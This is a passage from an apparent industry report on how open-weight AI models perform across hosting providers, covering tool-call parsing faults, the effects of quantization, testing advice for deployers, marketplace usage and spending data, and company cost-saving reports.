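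### The Kimi Vendor Verifier of April 2026

Moonshot released a broader test with Kimi K2.6. Many of the poor results that users had reported came from wrong settings, such as the temperature, but Moonshot also found widespread differences between hosts that settings did not explain. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes six checks:

- whether the host enforces the required settings, which it must pass before the other checks begin
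- reading text in images, a five-minute test
- answering questions about varied images
- competition mathematics with very long answers, to expose memory faults and damage from quantization that short tests miss
- the tool-call test from the K2 Vendor Verifier
- a full coding task, which Moonshot has not published because it needs a sandbox

A complete run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, which is reasonable for a host but too much for most deployers. Moonshot also promised a public leaderboard and early access to new models, so that hosts can find faults before customers do.

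### How vLLM lost most of Kimi K2's tool calls

vLLM is free serving software that many hosts use. When one of its contributors ran Moonshot's 4,000 requests through it with K2 0905, only 218 valid calls came back, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's service. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes three faults:

- **The prompt stopped too early.** Kimi's template has an option that adds a marker to open the assistant's turn. The model's files accepted this option without listing it by name, and for security reasons vLLM passes on only listed options. It dropped this one silently, and the model carried on the conversation in plain text instead of making a call. The contributor found the fault by building the prompt separately and sending it to a lower-level interface, which fixed most of the failures. Moonshot then listed the option by name.
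- **Empty messages became stray code.** An earlier tool call in the conversation often had no text with it. vLLM converted the empty text into a list, and the template printed the list's code into the prompt. Moonshot changed the template to accept both forms.
- **The parser discarded usable calls.** Kimi labels each call in a form such as `functions.search:2`. If the history contained labels in another form, the model sometimes imitated them and wrote `search:2`. The parser looked for the full stop before the tool's name, did not find it, and threw the call away. Moonshot's own service avoids this by correcting old labels before the model reads them.

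After Moonshot's changes, the model was again calling tools at the right times. The number of valid calls rose to 1,007 according to the article's table, though its text gives 971. F1 against Moonshot's service reached 83.6%, about the same as between separate runs of that service.

But 318 of the 1,325 calls were still invalid. Some named a tool that had appeared earlier in the conversation but was not available in the current request, such as an image generator. Moonshot's service prevents this with constrained decoding, which vLLM did not have for Kimi at the time. The lack of constrained decoding probably also explains why four hosts in Moonshot's November test of K2 0905 had nearly identical results, with 72% to 73% of their calls valid.

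Two of the three faults damaged the model's input text, so a deployer who checks only the output parser would miss them.

### Serving faults with other models

A host with no parser for a model's tool-call format returns the call as ordinary text. In *Your model isn’t bad at tool calling. Your serving stack is*, Wilson (2026) describes voice agents that read such calls aloud to customers. Models that write out their reasoning need another parser to separate the reasoning from the reply, and an error in that parser can also lose the call. The article explains the fault well but gives few measurements, and it promotes the hosting service of Wilson's employer, LiveKit.

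Streaming, in which the host sends the reply in small pieces as the model writes it, also causes faults. Some of vLLM's parsers could produce invalid tool calls when one piece held more than one token. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes improved parsers that the models' developers contributed to vLLM.

NVIDIA published tests of its own serving software, Dynamo, in June 2026. It sent each of seven open-weight models between 36 and 48 test requests, many of them once with streaming and once without. It then judged whether each failure came from Dynamo, a category that includes timeouts, or from something else, usually the model. The table is from NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* (2026).

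| Model | Failures, released version | Caused by Dynamo | Failures, development version | Caused by Dynamo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 22 of 36 | 21 | 2 of 36 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 14 of 48 | 2 | 14 of 48 | 2 |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 8 of 46 | 2 | 4 of 46 | 2 |
| GLM 5.1 | 4 of 48 | 4 | 3 of 48 | 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 of 48 | 2 | 2 of 46 | 2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 1 of 48 | 1 | 0 of 46 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 of 46 | 0 | 0 of 46 | 0 |

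Kimi K2.6 would have looked useless for tool calls in the released version of the software, but nearly all its failures disappeared after NVIDIA fixed a fault that put calls in the model's reasoning instead of the structured field. A similar fault could also explain Kimi K2.6's surprisingly low score on ToolBench-X, though this is a guess. By contrast, 12 of GPT-OSS's 14 failures remained in the newer version, and NVIDIA attributed them to the model or left them for further inspection. In several cases, GPT-OSS made one call when the request needed more than one.

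The probes were few and NVIDIA chose them to expose known problems, so the failure rates say little about ordinary use.

Input and output faults made up only 4% of the bugs studied in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025), but a few faults can do a lot of damage. In vLLM's case, they lost more than four-fifths of the calls.

Serving software can also improve how a model recovers from failed tool calls. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) modified a serving program so that it keeps the failed call in the history and adds a new user message describing the failure and instructing the model to retry, correct the call or stop. On a benchmark of tool failures, this raised success on tasks with visible errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference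 on a second set of 24 tasks. A deployer can add the same message in its own harness, whichever host it uses.

### OpenRouter's Exacto and Auto Exacto

OpenRouter can compare hosts on real traffic because it passes requests to many of them. Since August 2025, it has checked whether each tool call is valid JSON, names an available tool, and fits that tool's schema. It has now checked billions of calls.

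In October 2025 OpenRouter introduced Exacto, which sent requests for five models only to hosts that OpenRouter had chosen by hand for their good record on tool calls. *Auto Exacto* (Oliva, 2026) describes Exacto's successor, which started in March 2026 and updates its rankings about every five minutes. It ranks hosts by speed, the tool-call checks and two recurring benchmarks, and moves hosts that do unusually badly for a given model to the end of the list. OpenRouter applies it by default to requests with tools.

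The table shows the changes that Oliva reported after the switch from routing based mainly on price.

| Model | Tool-call errors before | After | Airline tasks solved before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | about 8% | near 1% | not given | similar to Z AI's own service |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.6% | 3.5% | 53% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | not given | 16% lower | 69% | 74% |

The fall in GLM-5's error rate could matter a lot for long jobs. By the earlier compounding formula, an agent making 20 requests would make no invalid calls 19% of the time at an 8% error rate and 82% of the time at 1%, though the harness can repair many invalid calls.

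DeepSeek's error rate fell much less than GLM-5's, but its success on the τ-bench-family airline tasks rose by five points. Oliva says this gain is statistically significant. If the gain is real, some hosts were probably also worse in ways that format checks can't detect. The two-point gain for gpt-oss-120b could easily be due to chance. Even running 50 tasks 20 times each before and after the change would not reliably detect a difference that small.

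These results come from OpenRouter, a marketplace testing its own product, and cover about two days. It compared one period with the next rather than assigning requests at random, so a change in customers or their tools could account for part of the improvement.

OpenRouter's error rate also misses tool calls that come back as text because the host has no parser. The rate currently covers only requests that end in a structured tool call, and counts a request as an error if at least one of its calls is invalid. OpenRouter may log a call returned as text, but doesn't include it in the rate. A host that returns every call as text could therefore have no recorded errors, although the airline benchmark should expose the problem.

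Rerouting can also raise costs, because better hosts may charge more and switching hosts partway through a conversation loses the cache. In the earlier 40-turn example, moving Kimi K3.1 Pro to an equally priced host just before the last call would add about 15 cents to a 55-cent input bill. Deployers who care most about caching can sort hosts by price, which turns Auto Exacto off.

### Quantization or faulty software

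People often blame quantization when a host performs badly. Hosts do have a motive to quantize, since lower precision saves them money. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) notes that several hosts on OpenRouter serve models at 8-bit or 4-bit precision, and quotes a statement in DeepInfra's documentation that changing precision "inevitably changes behavior".

Oliva has not seen quantization alone measurably affect tool calls and thinks parsers are more often the cause of failures. Novita, running a model at 4-bit precision, did better than hosts running it at 8-bit. Some models, including K2 Thinking and K2.6, are published at 4-bit precision, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* page. A host that serves K2 Thinking in its published format has not reduced its precision, so the wide spread in Moonshot's results for that model probably has other causes.

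However, hosts differ in many ways at once, so a moderate effect of quantization could go unnoticed. Controlled tests avoid this by changing only the precision. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models on customer-service tasks from τ²-bench at 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit precision. Task success did not change significantly for any of them.

On telecom tasks, Gemma-4-31B's success rate was 66.7% at 16-bit precision and 65.4% at 4-bit, but the share of its calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. Nearly all of these were real tools that belonged to the customer's side of the simulation, and the 16-bit model had made the same mistakes. The success rate hardly changed because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per conversation. If it had allowed only two, the gap would have been 16.7 points.

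No model got significantly worse at 8-bit precision. The Qwen3.6 models rarely named tools that weren't available when run at full precision, and they did not get significantly worse at 4-bit. A deployer can therefore get some warning of a decline at 4-bit by checking how often a model makes this error at full precision. Reminding Gemma of its tool list after each failed call removed most of these errors and raised the 4-bit version's success rate to 71.3%.

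Coding agents show a similar pattern. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) compared 16-bit and 4-bit versions of four models on 115 competition problems and found no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had the largest drop, from 13.9% to about 11%, which may be a real loss that 115 problems were too few to confirm. Tool use changed more. Devstral, a model built for agents, made a valid tool call on 8.7% of problems at 16-bit precision and on 1.2% in one of the 4-bit versions.

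The risk is much greater below 4 bits. Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, tested three small models on tool tasks with Polish instructions. The best solved 72% of tasks at 3-bit precision and 4% at 2-bit, and the other two also collapsed between those levels. An early version of the test had put the collapse between 4-bit and 3-bit because of a scoring error that marked models wrong for rounding an intermediate result.

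How software parses a model's output can reverse the apparent effect of quantization. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) compared 8-bit and 4-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B on recovery from temporary tool failures. With one prompt and a lenient parser, the 8-bit version was 28.3 points ahead. When Hu rescored the same logs with a strict parser, the 8-bit version was 15 points behind because it broke the required format far more often.

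Faulty serving software is the first cause to suspect when there is a large gap between two hosts. Fixing it has restored hundreds of tool calls without changing the model's parameters. Quantization to 4 bits is a more plausible cause of a smaller loss, especially if the model already makes the same mistakes at full precision. All the controlled tests here used models with 35 billion parameters or fewer, so they are weaker evidence about the much larger models that hosts sell.

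### What to test before and after signing up

Wilson's test takes about a minute. The deployer sends the host a question about the weather in Tokyo along with a weather tool, then checks that the tool call is in the structured field of the raw reply. If the call is in the message text instead, changing the prompt or the tool definitions won't help, and the deployer needs a different host or interface. The test is worth repeating with streaming on and off, with reasoning on and off, and with earlier tool calls in the conversation, since all of these have exposed faults.

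For a fuller check of a K2 Thinking host, EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* provides 2,000 of Moonshot's requests with the reference replies. *Vendor Verifier* applies the same method to other models. Deployers can also use requests saved from their own trials, running them first twice on the developer's own service, to see how much the model's replies normally vary, and then on the candidate host. Telling a host with 99% valid calls from one with 97% takes about 800 calls from each. Running some complete tasks afterward helps catch calls that are valid but wrong.

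The host's limits and settings need testing too. Epoch found that some hosts cut replies off before their advertised output limits, and Li and colleagues found that some offered shorter context windows than others for the same model. The deployer should send its longest expected prompt and ask for its longest expected reply. It can also send a hard problem at low and high reasoning effort and compare the number of tokens used. If the numbers are about the same, the host may be ignoring the setting, as Azure did. On a marketplace, the deployer should use a single host for these tests, or the results will mix several services.

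Once the system is live, the logs should record for each host how often the model calls a tool, how many calls are valid, and how often call markers appear in ordinary text. A sudden fall in the number of calls is as much a warning as a rise in invalid ones. The shop's program should also treat an empty reply as a failure, because Li and colleagues found that some hosts returned empty replies with a success code. The logs should also include token counts, since Oliva occasionally sees a host use 30% more tokens than the median on the same tasks.

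Hosts keep changing their software, so the deployer should rerun its saved requests regularly and after any announced upgrade. If the results get worse, it can switch to a second host that has already passed the same tests.

### Variation in proprietary services

Proprietary models are less likely to have mismatched templates and parsers, because the developer usually writes both. Their results can still depend on which interface the deployer uses. Epoch notes that OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified with its newer Responses API over the older Chat Completions format, which most hosts imitate. Anthropic supports only some of its features through Chat Completions. The largest reported difference comes from MiniMax, an open-weight developer, which says its model scored 23 percentage points higher on τ-bench through its own interface than through the standard one.

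There is much less public evidence on whether a proprietary model behaves the same on its developer's service as on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. A deployer can check by replaying its saved requests on each service. If the results differ, the cause is harder to find than with an open-weight model, whose published parameters the deployer can run itself to see whether the fault is in the model or the host. For a proprietary model, it can only compare the services with one another and with its own earlier results.

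## Usage records and surveys of deployers

Marketplaces and payment companies record which models deployers buy, and surveys collect deployers' reasons for their choices. Some of the 2026 headlines from these sources seem to contradict each other, largely because they are based on counts of different things.

### Four ways to count use

Suppose ten insurers use Claude Fable 5.2 to draft decisions on difficult claims, and two of them also use DeepSeek V4 Flash to sort incoming documents. In one month, Fable processes 100 million input tokens in 5,000 requests, and Flash processes 900 million in 450,000 requests. At the input prices given earlier, $8 and 14 cents per million tokens, Fable costs $800 and Flash costs $126. The example leaves out output and caching.

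| Measure | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 90% | 10% |
| Share of requests | 99% | 1% |
| Share of the insurers using it | 20% | 100% |
| Share of spending | 14% | 86% |

Token counts alone could suggest that insurers have moved to DeepSeek, although payments alone could suggest that hardly any have.

### OpenRouter's traffic

OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model handles on its marketplace. Customers pay the developer's posted price plus a small fee and can change models by editing one line of text, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026). Weekly traffic grew from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. Programming accounts for half of the tokens that OpenRouter classifies by use, so its rankings mostly reflect what software developers choose.

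Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that traffic reached 210 trillion tokens in the week ending 22 November. Six of the nine busiest models were Chinese, and those six handled 111 trillion tokens, or 53% of the total.

Open-weight models' share of spending is probably much smaller than their share of tokens. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) uses more detailed OpenRouter records, which include what customers actually paid. In the week of 13 April 2026, open-weight models handled 48.4% of tokens but accounted for 15.3% of spending, so an average open-weight token cost about a fifth as much as a proprietary one. By August, open-weight models handled 69.1% of tokens, according to a count by the investor Tunguz.

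### Requests that call tools

OpenRouter records why each reply ended, including whether the model called a tool. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns* counts every token in a request that ended in a tool call as agent use, including the resent history. This is a reasonable way to find agents, but it gives a lot of weight to long conversations. For example, a 100,000-token request that ends in a one-line tool call counts as 100,000 tokens of agent use.

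The web-hosting company Vercel runs a similar service, AI Gateway, which passes its customers' requests to many models. In May 2026, just under a quarter of the gateway's requests ended in a tool call, but those requests accounted for well over half of the tokens, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026). On average, they were therefore more than three times as long as the other requests.

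Coding agents use tools constantly, so their traffic gives some idea of which models handle tool use. In July, DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the gateway's coding tokens, while Anthropic accounted for more than 80% of the spending, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Developers also seem to have used Kimi K3 for agents as soon as it launched that month. Requests to it were about twelve times as long as those to Kimi K2.5 from the start, and by the end of July they were as long as those to Claude Opus 4.8.

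Deployers use open-weight models for tool calls on a large scale. The traffic data can't show how often those calls were correct, and even OpenRouter's published error rates cover only whether a call is valid.

### Vercel's tokens and dollars

Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 11% of AI Gateway's tokens in April and 29% in June, but accounted for less than 4% of June's spending. Only about one in eight enterprise customers was using one.

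In July, open-weight models' share of tokens rose to 36%, and their share of spending more than doubled to 8.6%. Nearly all of the extra spending went to Moonshot and Z AI, whose new models cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's. This is the best sign in the traffic data that some deployers now choose open-weight models for demanding work, not just because they are the cheapest.

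Vercel values every request at the developer's list price, so its spending figures don't reflect negotiated discounts. It counts only four open-weight developers that serve their own models, which leaves out models such as gpt-oss and Qwen.

The shares also change quickly. Google's share of tokens fell from nearly 40% in April to 11% in July, while DeepSeek's rose from less than 1% to a quarter. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reports that open-weight models reached a record 62% on 22 August, but warns against treating one gateway as the whole market. Swings this large may reflect a few big customers changing models.

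### Ramp's payment records

Ramp, a New York company that handles corporate spending, counts how many of its US business customers pay each AI company. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI in October 2026. A company that spends $20 counts as much in these figures as one that spends $2 million.

Ramp measures open-weight use indirectly, by counting customers that pay platforms offering many models, including open-weight ones. These customers made up 4.5% of businesses that spend on AI in January and 5.8% in June, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. The August figure was 6.4%, or 3.6% of all businesses, according to *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. Ramp thinks the true share is lower because some of these customers use the platforms only for proprietary models. But the count would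 miss companies that run open-weight models themselves or buy them as part of a larger cloud bill.

In June, 96.4% of these companies also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Their median AI spending that month was $248 per employee, compared with $10.59 for all businesses that spent money on AI. Cheap models seem to have let them do more rather than spend less, although companies that already spend heavily on AI are also more likely to try new models.

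Ramp's data give different impressions of DeepSeek's adoption depending on the measure. DeepSeek topped Ramp's list of trending software vendors in June, which tracks first-time purchases. But Shen (2026) reports in *More US firms turn to China’s DeepSeek over pricey Silicon Valley AI* that only 0.1% of businesses had paid DeepSeek directly in April. A vendor with very few customers doesn't need many new ones to top such a list.

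Many companies save money by choosing cheaper proprietary models. Ramp found that the average price its customers paid fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68 in September. Price cuts explain part of the drop, but the frontier models Opus, Fable and Sol's combined share of tokens also fell, from a peak of 53% in August to 45%, while cheaper models such as Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.6 Terra grew. Some businesses told Ramp that they had made a cheaper model the company-wide default. Ramp does not think open-weight models drove these changes.

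In Ramp's data, 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from companies. These businesses are mainly venture-backed and work in technology, finance and technical services. Spending shares therefore mostly reflect what they spend, and an insurer with a few automated processes may have little in common with them.

### Where the 46% figure comes from

Several articles, including Pritchard's *Chinese AI Models* (2026), claim that Chinese models carry 46% of US enterprise token traffic. *Chinese AI Models Now Power 46% of US Enterprise Token Volume*, from nocode.tech, makes the stronger claim that US enterprises sent nearly half of their tokens through servers in Hangzhou and Shenzhen.

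Park's *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46%* takes the 46% figure from a CNBC investigation published on 7 July 2026, which used OpenRouter data. Chinese models had handled at least 30% of enterprise tokens on OpenRouter in every week since 8 February, compared with an average of 11% over the previous twelve months. Their highest share in a single week was 46%.

The figure covers one marketplace in its peak week. It leaves out what US companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, what they buy through the large clouds, and the models they run themselves. It also can't show where the servers were, because many American companies host Chinese open-weight models.

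Later counts from the same marketplace are higher. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Bloomberg put Chinese models' share of US companies' OpenRouter tokens at roughly 60% in July, and that GuruFocus estimated 63% for the first week of that month. The 63% estimate is hard to reconcile with a 46% peak published on 7 July, so the counts probably differ in the weeks they cover or in how they identify a US company.

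A survey gives some idea of how much of the market OpenRouter misses. For Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report on business spending on AI, the polling company Morning Consult questioned about 400 US decision-makers between 8 and 26 September. They were responsible for more than $4 billion of AI spending. 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！*, and 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) give the main results on open-weight models:

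- Their share of US enterprise tokens rose from 11% to 19% in a year.
- Their share of model spending fell from 6% to 4%.
- Their average price fell to $0.13 per million tokens, compared with about $0.70 for proprietary models.
- Chinese models took 89% of the money spent on open-weight models.

Open-weight models' share of tokens can grow while their share of spending shrinks because their tokens are cheaper. If 19% of tokens cost $0.13 per million and 81% cost $0.70, the cheaper tokens account for 4% of spending. The 89% is a share of that 4%, so Chinese open-weight models take about 3.6% of model spending. Since all open-weight models handle 19% of tokens, Chinese ones can't handle 46% unless the survey is badly wrong.

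Menlo estimates that open-weight models handled about 2,900 trillion tokens a month by September. If open-weight models had a 19% share, this implies about 15,000 trillion for all models. OpenRouter's worldwide traffic in November was about 900 trillion tokens a month, or 6% of that total. These figures are rough because survey respondents may not know how many tokens their company uses. Menlo has also invested in Anthropic, which has an interest in low estimates for open-weight models.

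The table compares the three estimates of open-weight use.

| Source, 2026 | Whose use | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter records, April | All OpenRouter customers | 48% | 15% |
| Vercel, July | AI Gateway customers | 36% | 8.6% |
| Menlo survey, September | US enterprises | 19% | 4% |

Open-weight models have higher shares on services that make it easy to switch models. Developers who want to try open-weight models have good reason to use such a service, while companies happy with a single proprietary model can buy it directly. In all three sources, open-weight models' share of tokens is three to five times their share of spending.

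### How demand responds to price

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use across models. It concludes that demand responds weakly to price, and that people use proprietary models for high-value work and open-weight models for large amounts of lower-value work.

The division of work is plausible, but the comparison is poor evidence of how price affects use, because expensive models are usually better. Suppose one model costs twice as much as another and is just enough better that deployers use both equally. A graph of use against price would show a flat line, as if price didn't matter, even if halving either model's price would double its use.

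A better test would keep quality fixed, for example by comparing hosts that charge different prices for the same open-weight model. Even then, list prices can mislead. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns* notes that public OpenRouter data contain only posted prices, not what customers paid. For agents, caching can make the two very different.

Vercel's July figures suggest that deployers move work when cheaper models become available. The average price per token fell by 13.6%, and it would have stayed about the same if customers had kept June's mix of models. Among thousands of teams with substantial use in both months, three in four moved at least a tenth of their tokens to different models. Some may have moved for better quality, and a quarter of teams ended up paying at least 20% more per token. Total spending still rose by 37%, because customers used 59% more tokens.

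Claude Fable 5 is at the other end of the market. A month after its release, it accounted for 6% of the Anthropic tokens that Ramp's customers bought and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic models, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. Ramp concluded that the extra performance wasn't worth the price to businesses. That conclusion was premature, because export controls had taken the model off the market for nearly three weeks, and it made up about 20% of Anthropic's July revenue on Vercel's gateway at list prices. Ramp and Vercel also have different groups of customers, and a model's first month is a short time to judge demand in either group.

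Deployers can also use more than one model. Most enterprise customers of Okta, which manages company logins, used more than one AI platform in June 2026. But only 35.8% of applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in a month, according to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns*. Both can be true because a company can use one model for its coding agent and another for customer service. But on Vercel's gateway, most large applications, those with at least a million requests, used eleven or more models.

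*Demand for LLMs* (2025) also studied applications that use several models, but relied on OpenRouter's public lists of the top 20 applications for each model. Those lists leave out small applications and any whose owners keep their usage private, so they probably make using several models look more common than it is.

### What deployers say about cost

In July 2026, the consultancy EY (2026) polled at least 500 US executives ranked senior vice president or above. Of those whose organisations were investing in AI, 82% said they were concerned about token use and its costs. TechInformed's *Token costs change how companies spend on AI, EY finds* reports that 98% of those using tools billed by the token had reconsidered some part of their approach, but that question was so broad that almost anyone could agree. A more useful result is that only about 65% of organisations monitored their use and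 had clear spending limits, so roughly a third may not know which of their applications are expensive.

In one survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 93% of respondents had exceeded their AI budgets. In another, a fifth said their organisations had restricted the use of AI because of operating costs. McKinsey's *Is that AI agent worth it?* attributes the overruns to wider use, the move from subscriptions to usage-based billing, and running simple tasks on expensive models. Only the last is a matter of choosing the wrong model. A company can also exceed its budget because it underestimated how much people would use the system.

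In a survey of 140 companies by the bank UBS, the biggest barrier to adopting AI was an unclear return on investment, and lack of budget was not among the top five, according to CoinEx. In a later UBS survey, companies were reducing model costs by sending different tasks to different models, using small models for low-value requests, and cutting unnecessary calls. Most large enterprises did not yet treat Chinese open-weight models as a priority (Longport's *UBS Corporate Survey*).

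PYMNTS's *Soaring AI Costs Push Enterprise Buyers to Cheaper Chinese Models* (2026) summarises June interviews in which executives told the Financial Times that they had taken similar measures, including capping usage, moving some work to older and cheaper models, and adopting open-weight ones. Open-weight models are thus one of several ways to save money, and often not the first that a large company tries.

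### Other reasons for choosing a model

Menlo gives control as a second reason for using open-weight models, after price. Deployers can train these models further on their own data and depend less on the largest developers. But in Menlo's 2026 survey, only 10% of AI developers trained models further, up from 6% a year earlier, and 91% of those used an outside partner. Control may still matter to companies that only want to be able to change hosts or keep their data in-house, but price is the likelier reason most others choose open-weight models.

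Surveys from before the 2026 surge in open-weight traffic show little switching. Tully, Das and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 150 technical leaders for Menlo's *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*. Over the previous year, 11% of teams had changed provider, 66% had moved to a newer model from the same provider, and 23% had changed nothing, according to BigDATAwire. In January 2026, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published a survey of chief information officers at 100 of the world's 2,000 largest companies. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) concluded from it that a few developers still dominated, in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*.

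None of these results ranks price against context window or tool-call reliability, so they don't show how many deployers rejected a cheap model because its calls failed, or paid extra for a context window they didn't need. A useful survey would ask engineers which model they last rejected and why, since people tend to rate everything as important when asked about their priorities in general.

### Where the records and surveys disagree

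UBS found that large companies gave Chinese open-weight models low priority, while those models were handling most of US companies' tokens on OpenRouter. Both can be true because a few heavy users can produce most of a marketplace's tokens, whereas a survey counts each company once. Ramp's records are consistent with this explanation: few companies used multi-model platforms, and those that did spent heavily.

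Concern about cost has not generally reduced spending on AI. AI spending by Ramp's customers rose 1.65% in October to a new peak, even though the average price per token had fallen 21% over a month. Executives who say they are cutting costs may mean the cost of each task, while their companies automate more tasks.

The low rate of switching in 2025 may be compatible with Vercel's finding that three in four teams changed part of their model mix in a single month. A team can change its mix without changing provider, for example by moving a tenth of its tokens from one Claude model to another. Vercel's customers also chose a service built for switching, and the open-weight models available in 2026 were much better than those available in 2025.

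### What neither can show

Traffic through a marketplace can misrepresent even its own customers' preferences. The deployer of a successful product may switch to a direct contract with a model's developer to save the fee or get a discount. The product's tokens then disappear from the marketplace's records, as if the deployer had stopped using the model. Free models' totals can be inflated because people use them for experiments they would not pay for.

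Token counts also make inefficient models look more popular. In ToolTurns, GLM-5.2 made more than twice as many tool calls as Claude Opus 4.8 but resolved slightly fewer requests. Given the same work, GLM-5.2 would probably handle more tokens. A rise in a model's token share can therefore mean that more deployers chose it, that they gave it longer jobs, or that it needed more attempts to finish the same work.

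Most importantly, a purchase doesn't show whether the choice worked out. In GLM-5.2's first two weeks on Vercel's gateway, the number of customers trying it grew much faster than the number of tokens they used, which suggests that many were only testing it. Some will have moved real work to it and others will have gone back to their old model, but the customer count includes both. Long-term use is better evidence, though a deployer may keep a mediocre model because replacing it would mean rewriting prompts and repeating tests. A model that often makes valid but wrong tool calls can also stay in use for a long time if nobody checks the results.

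## Company reports and trials of dividing work between models

Companies that have moved work to open-weight models know how much they saved and whether the cheaper model did the job properly, neither of which appears in purchase records. Several have published their savings, but very few have explained how they tested quality.

### AT&T

AT&T, the American telecoms company, processes 45 billion tokens a day. At that volume, cutting the average price by $1 per million tokens would save about $16 million a year. In September 2026 it ran about 40% of its AI workload on open-weight models and aimed to reach 70% within a year, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *미 기업들, 비용 줄이려 개방형 AI모델로 돌아서* (이, 2026). *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI* (Tan, 2026) reports that the share was 20% in May.

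Andy Markus, AT&T's chief data and AI officer, told Tan that the company was saving up to 80% on AI costs compared with earlier in the year. That figure probably applies to particular workloads rather than the whole bill. If all tasks cost the same, moving 40% of the work would save at most 40%, even if the open-weight models were free. AT&T moves a task if accuracy doesn't noticeably fall, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), but the article gives no accuracy figures.

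AT&T added a router to the AI tools its employees use. The router is a program that judges how complex a task is and decides whether a cheaper model will do, according to PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source*. Mark Austin, the vice president responsible, said that the cost of some advanced tasks, such as coding, fell by as much as 56%, while quality fell by 2%, the one quality figure AT&T has given for these tools. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, quotes this but describes it as a 56% cut in AT&T's AI bill, which is a much larger claim. AT&T's own goal is to keep employees' spending on Anthropic and OpenAI models flat, according to Holmes, in *AT&T is Using Open Source Models to Curb Anthropic Bills*.

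It isn't clear what the 2% measures. If it means a success rate two points lower, and a task cost $1 before routing, the router saves money only when a failure costs less than $28. It would then suit summarising old code, but possibly not changing the billing system, where a failure could cost more.

AT&T also trains open-weight models further. It turned Google's Gemma 4 into a telecoms model because most large models did not cover enough of the industry's language, according to Fierce Network's *Open models are driving AT&T’s AI ‘tokenomics’ strategy*. A smaller company may not get the same quality from Gemma without similar training, which it would have to pay for.

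### Savings at other companies

The table shows what five other companies have reported. Tinder's case comes from the Financial Times report, and Gergely describes Pinterest's and Uber's. Detail, which finds software bugs, and Lindy, which sells an AI assistant, appear in 智东西's *OpenAI、Anthropic急了？* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal article. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *U.S. Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Cost Pressures Mount* reports that Lindy later decided to move all its traffic.

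| Company | What moved to open-weight models | Reported cost | Evidence on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinder | Some requests from non-technical users | No saving given | An executive's opinion |
| Pinterest | Its assistant, among other uses | Under 8% of comparable proprietary models, per transaction | "Superior performance", without figures |
| Uber | Some tasks, alongside many other changes | 52% less per AI session | Weekly tests on real work; no noticeable loss reported |
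| Lindy | All traffic, from Claude to DeepSeek | About a tenth of Claude Sonnet's | An executive's opinion |
| Detail | About 90% of its workload, to GLM and its own models | No saving given | None given |

Tinder's projected yearly spending on AI rose from about $1 million in January to $10 million in July. Tinder moved requests because of this rise, so the figures don't show what the move saved. Vinay Kuruvila, Tinder's chief technology officer, thinks frontier models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable are already good enough for about 90% of the company's tasks. He sees no reason to keep paying for them once open-weight models catch up.

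Lindy's founder said DeepSeek V4 matched Claude Sonnet at handling inboxes, managing calendars, drafting emails and transcribing meetings. These are fairly easy tasks, and Sonnet is not Anthropic's most capable model. Pinterest trained its models on its own data, which may well explain why it prefers them to general ones.

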